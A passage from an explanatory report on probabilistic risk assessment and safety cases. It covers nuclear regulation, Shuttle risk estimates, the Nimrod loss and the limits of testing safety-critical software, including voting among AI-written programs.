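Suppose the operator of the invented plant wants to test its diesel generators every three months instead of every month. A fault that stops a generator from starting could then stay hidden three times as long, so the chance of a failed start rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and each generator's total failure probability rises from 2% to 3%. The same calculation gives 11.1 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, an increase of 4.6. Large early releases increase by 2.3 per 10 million reactor-years. Both increases fall in the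 middle row of the table, so the operator must show that the whole plant is within its limits. Loss of power would also exceed the 10% share that the advisory committee favoured.

The operator could offset the increase, perhaps by buying a portable generator. If the combined change clearly lowers both frequencies, it meets the guide's condition on risk without a calculation of the plant's total. A low risk estimate does not entitle an operator to use the rest of the budget at once. The NRC considered a more permissive policy in theory, which would have let operators drop any measure not required for adequate protection. It chose to allow only small increases because the estimates are uncertain and engineers keep discovering new safety problems. Small increases can also accumulate. A hundred changes that each added just under 1 in a million would use almost the entire limit, so the guide also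 covers how to track cumulative changes.

The operator must also consider uncertainty, which the NRC divides into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs, such as a generator's failure rate, and accounting for it can raise the average result. Suppose a plant has two generators of the same type, and an analyst thinks that generators of this type fail either 1% or 3% of the time, with equal probability. Because both generators share the same unknown rate, the average chance that both fail is (0.01² + 0.03²)/2, or 5 in 10,000, even if their failures are otherwise independent. Squaring the average rate of 2% would give only 4 in 10,000.

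Model uncertainty comes from the choice of method, such as how to represent operators' mistakes or failures that share a cause. Analysts usually deal with it by repeating the calculation under other reasonable assumptions. Completeness uncertainty comes from what the analysis leaves out, and the NRC considers its size difficult or impossible to determine. For example, there is no accepted way to calculate how much a badly run organisation adds to a plant's risk.

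### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Before 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the risk from a whole power reactor. US regulators chose a set of severe accidents and required designers to show, with cautious assumptions, that a plant could withstand them. The Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led for the US government, introduced the combination of event trees and fault trees that analysts still use. Rasmussen's team analysed two plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

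The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed the method but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites.

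Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on sudden breaks in the largest pipes. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident involved both. The accident convinced many engineers that the study's method could reveal dangers the older approach neglected, though it did not prove that Rasmussen's numbers were right. In May 1979 the advisory committee recommended that the NRC set numerical safety goals, and in 1980 the committee drafted the first trial version.

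### Predicted and observed core damage

Commercial reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. In that time, cores have melted in one reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is about one damaged reactor per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one accident per 6,700 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. Some analysts also include smaller fuel melts, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France, which raises the rate.

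If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, one can calculate how surprising the three main ones are.

| Predicted core damage frequency | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.8% |

The record is therefore consistent with an average at the US limit, but somewhat hard to reconcile with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate and very hard to reconcile with an average of 1 in 50,000.

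One explanation for the gap is that the predictions omitted important causes. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the grid connection. A tsunami then flooded nearly all of the backup generators, because it was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. An analysis of only equipment failures inside the plant would have left out this accident. It would also have treated the three meltdowns as separate events, although the same wave caused them all.

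The other explanation is that the predictions describe different plants from the ones that had accidents. Chernobyl's design was prone to power surges and had no Western-style containment, and nobody had calculated a core damage frequency for it. After Three Mile Island, US plants improved their control rooms and operator training. A low estimate for a modern reactor could be correct even if older reactors were much more dangerous.

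Both explanations are probably partly right, but the second is easy to abuse. After any accident, somebody can find a feature that other plants lack and use it to exclude the damaged plant from the comparison. Fukushima's reactors were General Electric boiling-water reactors, a type that also operates in the United States. The record since Fukushima is also too short to settle the question. The world's reactors have run for roughly 6,500 reactor-years without another meltdown, which supports a 95% upper bound of only about 1 in 2,200 per reactor-year. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or about 70 years of operation by the present world fleet.

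Comparisons between similar plants give another reason for caution about risk estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US advocacy group critical of the industry's risk studies, points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but revising the analysis reduced the ratio to two. Some of the remaining difference may be real.

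### Defence in depth

Engineers protect a reactor against mistakes in the risk calculation by giving it several layers of defence. The newest US licensing rule, as Lexaris reproduces it, defines defence in depth as two or more independent and redundant layers that compensate for uncertainty, so that safety never depends on only one. A plant has systems to prevent core damage, a containment in case they fail, and an evacuation plan in case the containment fails too.

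Containment reduces the effect of causes of core damage that the analysts overlooked, as two hypothetical designs show. The first has a calculated core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years and no containment. The second has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years and a containment that holds in nine accidents out of ten. Both therefore have a calculated release frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years. If the analysts overlooked a cause that damages the core once in 10,000 reactor-years in either design, the release frequency rises to 11 in 100,000 for the first design but only 2 in 100,000 for the second.

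The advisory committee used similar reasoning in 1980. Because of sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures, it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the frequency of large-scale fuel melting was much below 1 in 10,000. It therefore proposed a separate limit on releases after the fuel has melted. In 1993 it warned that without separate objectives a plant could have excellent protection for its core but a marginal containment.

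Extra layers of protection guard against an overlooked cause of failure only if that cause leaves the next layer intact. At Fukushima, the loss of power that stopped the cooling also made it harder to relieve pressure in the containments, and the earthquake and tsunami made evacuation harder. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, operators must therefore examine whether a change would make one barrier more dependent on another, even when the calculated increase in risk is tiny.

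### The British approach

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by a curve that allows a lower frequency for accidents with larger radioactive releases. British regulators still set frequency targets by consequence, and most of their targets pair a level they expect new sites to meet with a stricter objective. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the risk that an accident at a new site kills any given person outside it to be no higher than 1 in 10,000 per year, and its objective is 1 in a million. For accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people, the corresponding figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

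By law, operators that meet the upper figure must still reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which means that they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a flood wall would prevent an accident that would cost £10 billion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Over 40 years the wall would save £4 million on average, before discounting. The operator would clearly have to build the wall if it cost £3 million, and probably if it cost £8 million, but not if it cost £400 million. No fixed multiple defines gross disproportion, so the operator and the regulator have to argue the cases in between. The duty still applies below the lower figure, although the regulator does not normally look for further improvements there.

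The US advisory committee's 1980 proposal was similar, with an upper limit, a lower goal and a duty to keep reducing risk where the cost was reasonable. The NRC dropped the general duty from its safety goals in 1983. Today, if the NRC wants an existing US plant to be safer than adequate protection requires, it must generally show that the improvement is substantial and justifies its cost, whereas in Britain the operator must show why it should not do more.

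In Britain, the operator must also write and maintain the plant's safety case, including any failure probability it claims for software, such as the one for the Sizewell B reactor. The regulator assesses the case, but the operator remains responsible for understanding the numbers, even if it bought the analysis from a contractor.

### Risk numbers under Part 53

The NRC's newest licensing rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains that the rule is optional, so companies can still apply under the older rules. Under Part 53, an applicant must choose "comprehensive risk metrics" and show that the plant meets objectives for them. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* sets no numerical limit on overall risk and requires only that the objectives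 be acceptable to the NRC and provide an appropriate level of safety.

Some commenters wanted the NRC to write a number into the rule. The NRC (2026) replied that the 1986 health goals were one acceptable approach but left applicants free to propose others. One reason is that some molten salt reactors use liquid fuel, so "core damage" may have no useful meaning for them. Designers can instead plot the frequency of each accident against the radiation dose at the site boundary, much as Farmer suggested, and check the total risk against the health goals.

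This flexibility has drawbacks. One commenter warned that vague requirements would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Another thought it unrealistic to expect a company to develop a new risk metric within a single application, when the NRC had needed years to develop its own. The NRC answered that applicants can use the established goals and that it plans further guidance. But if an applicant proposes both its own metric and the objective to be met, regulators will find it harder to compare the result with other plants.

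eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* allows an applicant to use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination. The plant's owner must keep the analysis up to date, with maintenance at least every five years until the plant closes permanently. Applicants must also analyse a set of severe accidents with deterministic methods, which Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes as assessing safety without considering how probable an event is. In that analysis, they can count only on equipment that meets the strictest quality requirements and on permitted human actions. A favourable probability does not exempt a plant from this analysis. The NRC told commenters that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough.

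The NRC is also changing who reviews the applications. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the advisory committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including new reactor technologies. The committee would therefore probably still question a company that has a first-of-a-kind reactor and its own risk metric, but it might not question one that repeats a familiar design.

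## The Space Shuttle and the Nimrod: risk claims that proved wrong

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the engineers who worked on the Shuttle put it at about 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that at the managers' figure NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA flew 135 missions in 30 years and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

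Twenty years after Challenger, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, exploded over Afghanistan. Its safety case graded hazards in words. In both programmes, people treated years of flying without a disaster as evidence that the danger was small.

### Where the Shuttle estimates came from

The official responsible for public safety at launches estimated the risk of the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. Because the Shuttle had two boosters, its risk of a booster failure was double these figures.

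NASA officials answered that the Shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If the officials meant that it ought to be, they had mistaken a target for a measurement. A National Academies committee that audited NASA's safety programme after the accident noted that the agency defined risk as a "chance (qualitative)" of loss, so its procedures did not require a number.

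Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, gave 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers gave 1 in 300, while their managers gave 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman estimated the risk of engine failure from test and flight records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half, after engineers had fixed many early faults. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so that was one surprise in 500 engine flights, which put the chance at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Known faults that nobody had yet fixed, such as cracked turbine blades, added to that risk.

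NASA's rules had also become looser as the evidence got worse. Originally, an engine could run for a given time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failing. For one set of turbine blades, NASA came to accept 1,375 seconds of running time, although inspectors had found cracks in blades that had run for exactly that long. NASA also stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a blade that broke completely, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

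The O-rings that sealed the booster joints, and whose failure destroyed Challenger, had a similar history. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, in one case to a third of their radius. In an experiment, a ring did not fail until the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If the expected load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

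Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the programme. The 24 successful flights before it showed, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of losing a Shuttle on each flight was below about 1 in 9. That record was consistent with the managers' figure, but also with a risk 10,000 times higher.

### Predictions and hindsight

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares several other estimates with a later reconstruction. Two early analyses, by Wiggins and Weatherwax, differed by a factor of at least 28. Probabilistic risk assessments followed in the 1990s and 2000s.

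| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.009% to 0.8% |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 90% |
| Limited assessments, 1990s | 1 in 234 and 1 in 131 | 11% and 28% |
| Full assessments | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 | 20% to 44% |

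The last two rows describe the Shuttle after the changes that followed Challenger, so comparing them with all 135 flights is somewhat unfair. The record effectively rules out the managers' figure, but two losses are too few to show which of the more serious estimates is most accurate. On their own, two losses in 135 flights are consistent with an average risk per flight anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

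*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), written as the programme ended, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at important points in the Shuttle's history. It put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main sources. At 1 in 12 per flight, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

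Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank, because more debris then struck the orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carried the crew. Changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%. By the end of the program, it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

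Benjamin also estimated how much of the early risk a good analyst could have calculated without knowing about the two accidents. Replacing the early risks from debris and booster failure with their much lower modern values lowered the estimated risk of the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. Just before Challenger, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found. These figures suggest that careful analysis would have exposed the managers' error but still been too optimistic. They are not an independent check on the model, because its builders knew how both Shuttles had been lost.

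John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme at the time of the retrospective study, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time", in an interview reproduced by collectSPACE. This is fair if he meant the figure of 1 in 12, since even the engineers' estimate was off by a factor of eight. But the booster record available before Challenger was enough to reject the figure of 1 in 100,000.

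New rockets generally fail more often than their risk assessments predict. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that the assessments usually model a mature vehicle, after tests and flights have removed many faults. Benjamin and colleagues found that initial risk was about 10 times the risk from known causes for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and 3 times for the American Atlas, all of which were developed in a hurry. For Delta the two were about equal, because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. An AI-assisted design that starts from proven parts could have the same advantage, but one that departs from them would need a larger margin for undiscovered causes of failure.

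### The heat-shield tiles

About 25,000 tiles glued to the orbiter's aluminium skin protected it from the heat of re-entry. In 1993, Paté-Cornell and a colleague, Paul Fischbeck, published an analysis of the chance that damaged tiles would destroy a Shuttle. An accident would start when a tile came off, either because workers had bonded it badly or because debris hit it. Neighbouring tiles might come off too. Hot gas could then burn through the skin and disable the equipment beneath it.

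The analysts mapped the heat, debris density, aerodynamic forces and importance of the equipment beneath the tiles across the orbiter. They combined these maps to find where a lost tile would matter most. The tiles contributed a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per mission, roughly a tenth of the total risk of about 1 in 100. The maintenance team at Kennedy Space Center used the combined map to find the tiles that most needed attention.

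The study also covered management changes, including more time for tile maintenance and tests by hand in the most critical areas. NASA adopted some of the measures but did not improve how the insulation was attached to the external tank, and pieces of insulation could still break off and hit the orbiter. In 2003 a piece struck Columbia's left wing and opened a hole. Hot gas entered through it during re-entry and destroyed the orbiter, killing all seven astronauts.

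The foam hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, not the tiles. The analysis therefore did not predict this exact accident, but it had identified the source of the debris and a remedy. One loss to debris in 113 flights does not refute the figure of 1 in 1,000, since at that rate the chance of at least one loss was about 11%.

One reviewer had rejected the study because it was not based on "data", meaning statistics on missions lost through tile failure. No mission had yet been lost that way, so this standard would have allowed a risk estimate only after the accident that the estimate was meant to prevent. Paté-Cornell replies that an analyst needs data on the parts and on how they depend on one another, and can combine these before a whole system has been lost.

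### The limit for commercial crews

When NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it set a limit of 1 in 270 on the chance of losing the crew during a mission of up to 210 days. That is a third of the risk NASA calculated for the Shuttle at the end of the program. Much of the risk comes from meteoroids and orbital debris, which can damage a capsule during its months at the station.

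The calculated risk was 1 in 276 for SpaceX's first crewed flight in 2020 and 1 in 295 for Boeing's in 2024. Both figures meet the limit, but SpaceX's does so by only 2%, a margin far smaller than the errors in the Shuttle estimates. If overlooked causes made the true risk three times the calculated one, 1 in 276 would become 1 in 92, about the same as the Shuttle's in its later years. To meet the limit despite such an error, the calculated risk would have to be 1 in 810 or lower. A factor of three may be too pessimistic for SpaceX, which had flown cargo in an earlier version of its capsule for years.

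Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 270 would take about 800 flights without a loss, so flights alone cannot soon confirm that the limit is met. On Boeing's flight, several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. Although the calculated risk had met the limit before launch, NASA was not confident enough about how the thrusters would behave on the way home, so it left the two astronauts at the station and brought the capsule back empty. The capsule landed safely.

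### The Nimrod's safety case

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire soon after refuelling in flight and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined the wider causes for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Its summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in a bay beside a fuel tank. A duct in the same bay could reach 400 degrees. It carried hot air between the engines so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight, as JPT's *Risk management* explains. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression.

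A fault tree would join the fuel leak and the hot surface with an AND gate, since a fire needed both. But the duct was hot whenever the crew used it, so the chance of a fire depended mainly on the leak. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. Manufacturers had introduced the design flaws in three stages: the duct in about 1969, a cooling system connected to it in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

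From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

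BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct that ignited XV230's fuel, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them.

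The project team then had to grade the remaining hazards. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, George Baber, who led the team, later told the inquest that the assessment had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. As with the 737 MAX, the mild classification meant there was no reason to look further. In November 2004, while the work was under way, a hot-air duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

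These failures stemmed from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe saw the safety case as paperwork, so they regarded an open hazard as incomplete paperwork too.

Thirty years without a fatal fire is limited evidence of safety. If a fleet flew 10,000 hours a year for that long without one, the 95% upper bound on its rate of fatal fires would be about 1 in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition on an airliner. Even that bound would apply only if the aircraft and its use had stayed the same, but the Nimrod gained permanent refuelling equipment halfway through its life, flew more intensively from the late 1990s and grew harder to maintain as it aged.

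### Haddon-Cave's recommendations

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to stress that they exist to manage risk, not to assume safety. He recommended that each type of aircraft have one concise risk case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' base had known that the original safety case existed. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services and their regulator to write the new risk cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

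Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, gives six principles for safety cases: they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The principles respond to faults that the Nimrod review found across military safety cases. Consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, wrote enormous documents that gave trivial hazards as much space as fatal ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process without asking whether the argument was right. AI makes long documents even easier to produce, so requiring operators to help write the case and understand it would matter at least as much when AI drafts it.

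Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, on how to approach safety cases for old aircraft. Engineers should look for present hazards and decide which ones need money first, rather than try to reconstruct the safety case that somebody ought to have written when the aircraft was new. The case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and list where they are not, because no system is absolutely safe.

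Haddon-Cave also warned about diagrams that break the claim "the system is safe" into smaller claims. The analyst may work backwards from the desired answer in the top box, and a chart several yards long can look convincing because nobody can follow it. Kelly's list of traps includes claiming that engineers have "acceptably mitigated" every hazard and citing a hazard log where this is much less clear.

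Many of these complaints had been made before the Nimrod's safety case was written, but that did not prevent the same faults. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that operators relied too much on consultants and that audits followed "paper trails". Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, now includes the Nimrod review's list of shortcomings and traps in its guide for inspectors.

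### Whether safety cases improve safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson argues that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An engineer asked to find ways the system could kill someone will search differently. The Nimrod fits this argument well, since the people involved began by assuming that the aircraft was safe. Leveson also argues that advocates have little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

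*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) draws a different lesson from the same accident. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230, which suggests that safety cases are crucial if people use them well. The facts partly support both readings. The hazard log contained H73, so someone following the method had identified the right place to look. But the method did not stop three organisations from approving a case with most of the work on that hazard undone.

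*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends safety cases in offshore oil and gas, where Britain required them after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. Wilkinson considers one of Leveson's criticisms of their offshore use unsubstantiated and contrary to published North Sea data. Wilkinson also thinks that Leveson's paper gives too much weight to the Nimrod, and that it usefully reminds readers that safety cases have limits but does not establish that they fail.

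Data from a single industry can't settle whether safety cases reduce accidents, because other changes usually accompany them. After Piper Alpha, Britain also moved offshore safety to a new regulator and companies changed their equipment and training, so a fall in accidents could have several causes. Major accidents are also so rare that a change in their rate is hard to detect. Suppose safety cases halve an industry's rate of major accidents from one every 10 years to one every 20. Thirty years without an accident would be fairly good evidence of improvement, because the probability of that at the old rate is only 5%. But even at the new rate, the industry would have only a 22% chance of going 30 years without one.

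*Safety Cases* (Habli, 2020) proposes more manageable questions. Researchers would first establish what the people who use safety cases need from them, then describe the steps by which a case is supposed to meet those needs, and finally choose how to measure whether it does. For example, a researcher could plant known errors in several safety cases and count how many the reviewers find, which would test one step without waiting for an accident.

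The answer may also depend on the purpose of the safety case. Sujan (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and argued that hospitals should use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. A hospital that writes a case for its own use can list an unsolved problem without endangering its approval. But a regulator still has to decide whether a reactor or an aircraft may operate, and that decision requires somebody to claim that the remaining risk is low enough.

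## Safety-critical software: how small a failure probability testing can show

Airliner manufacturers leave software errors out of their fault trees, but operators of British reactors claim a failure probability for the software that shuts a reactor down. Programs do not wear out, and one that gives a wrong answer to a particular input will give it every time. Failure still has a probability because nobody knows in advance when that input will arrive. If one demand in 5,000 triggers an error, the software's probability of failure on demand is 1 in 5,000. Engineers can put an upper bound on this probability by testing the program with inputs like those it will receive in service.

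### How much testing a claim needs

Like any other part, software that fails with probability p on each independent demand passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough failure-free demands to bring (1 − p)^n down to 1%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.01, so n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6/p

The approximation works because ln(0.01) is about −4.6 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. At 95% confidence, the same calculation gives 3/p. For software that runs continuously, such as flight controls, the calculation uses hours of operation instead of demands.

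| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free testing needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 4,603 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | about 46,000 demands |
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 460,000 hours, or about 53 years |
| 1 in 1 billion per hour | 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years |

The formula holds only if the test inputs occur as often as they will in service, the tester notices every failure, the failure probability stays constant, and nothing left in memory after one demand affects the next. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn against putting a long operating record into the formula without checking these conditions. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If earlier users never sent that combination,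 the record shows no such failures, however long it is, but the software will fail whenever a new user's equipment sends it.

Engineers may also be wrong about what the inputs are. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

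### The billion-hour problem

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculate that a flight-control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

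They also considered whether engineers could estimate the final program's failure probability by plotting the improvement as errors are fixed and extrapolating. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend holds far beyond the data.

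Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics. Suppose an assessor has no initial opinion about a program's failure probability, and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the chance that the next m demands also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, that is about one half. For a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the assessor must already have seen about a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also examined redundancy and good engineering practice, and concluded that combining all the evidence would support stronger claims, but not a failure probability as low as one in a billion.

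Testing can show much smaller failure probabilities when a program responds to separate demands and engineers can simulate them quickly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports a test system that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that rate, 32 cores would run 4.6 billion demands in about five days. A program whose input consists of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has only 134 million possible inputs, so the same computer could test all of them in under four hours. The main doubts would then be whether the expected outputs and the requirements are correct.

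This shortcut does not work for flight controls, because they respond to a continuous history of inputs and one test case may be a whole flight. The difficulty of testing flight software does not mean that it often fails. Ashmore cites the large amount of safety-critical software in service as evidence that development assurance works.

### Why several programs do not escape the limit

Engineers might instead hire three teams to write the same program and use the majority answer on each run. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail in about 3 runs in a trillion. Each program would need only a few million tests, which is feasible.

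John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more random cases.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of test cases. But there were 1,255 cases on which two or more versions failed, including two on which eight failed. If the versions failed independently, about 127 cases with two or more failures would be expected, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*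 (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They cautioned that the result came from one small program and did not show that voting is useless.

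Programs written independently can still tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a hard input with probability 1 in 10, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. Two programs fail together on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in a million expected if failures were independent. In general, the probability that both fail is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of the failure probability across inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

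Testers cannot easily rule out this effect. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so that independent failures would coincide about once in 10 billion hours for any pair. If they actually coincided once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would have about a 92% chance of producing no coincident failures. The testers might then conclude that the programs were independent and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low. To show that the voting system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to show that coincident failures are at least that rare, which takes as much testing as showing that a single program meets the same limit.

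AI has made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the initial tests. They failed together on 429 of a million cases, when 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the language or the agent often did not help, since many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

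Ron and colleagues still consider voting useful because it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures per million cases. In a risk budget, an engineer could justify a modest credit for voting between AI-written programs, but not one as large as squaring their individual failure rates would give.

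### Sizewell B

The Sizewell B reactor in England has two emergency shutdown systems. According to Hansard (1989), the record of British parliamentary debates, the primary system is computer-based and covers all faults, while the secondary system uses no computers and covers the more likely faults. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) adds that each system has four channels and acts when two agree.

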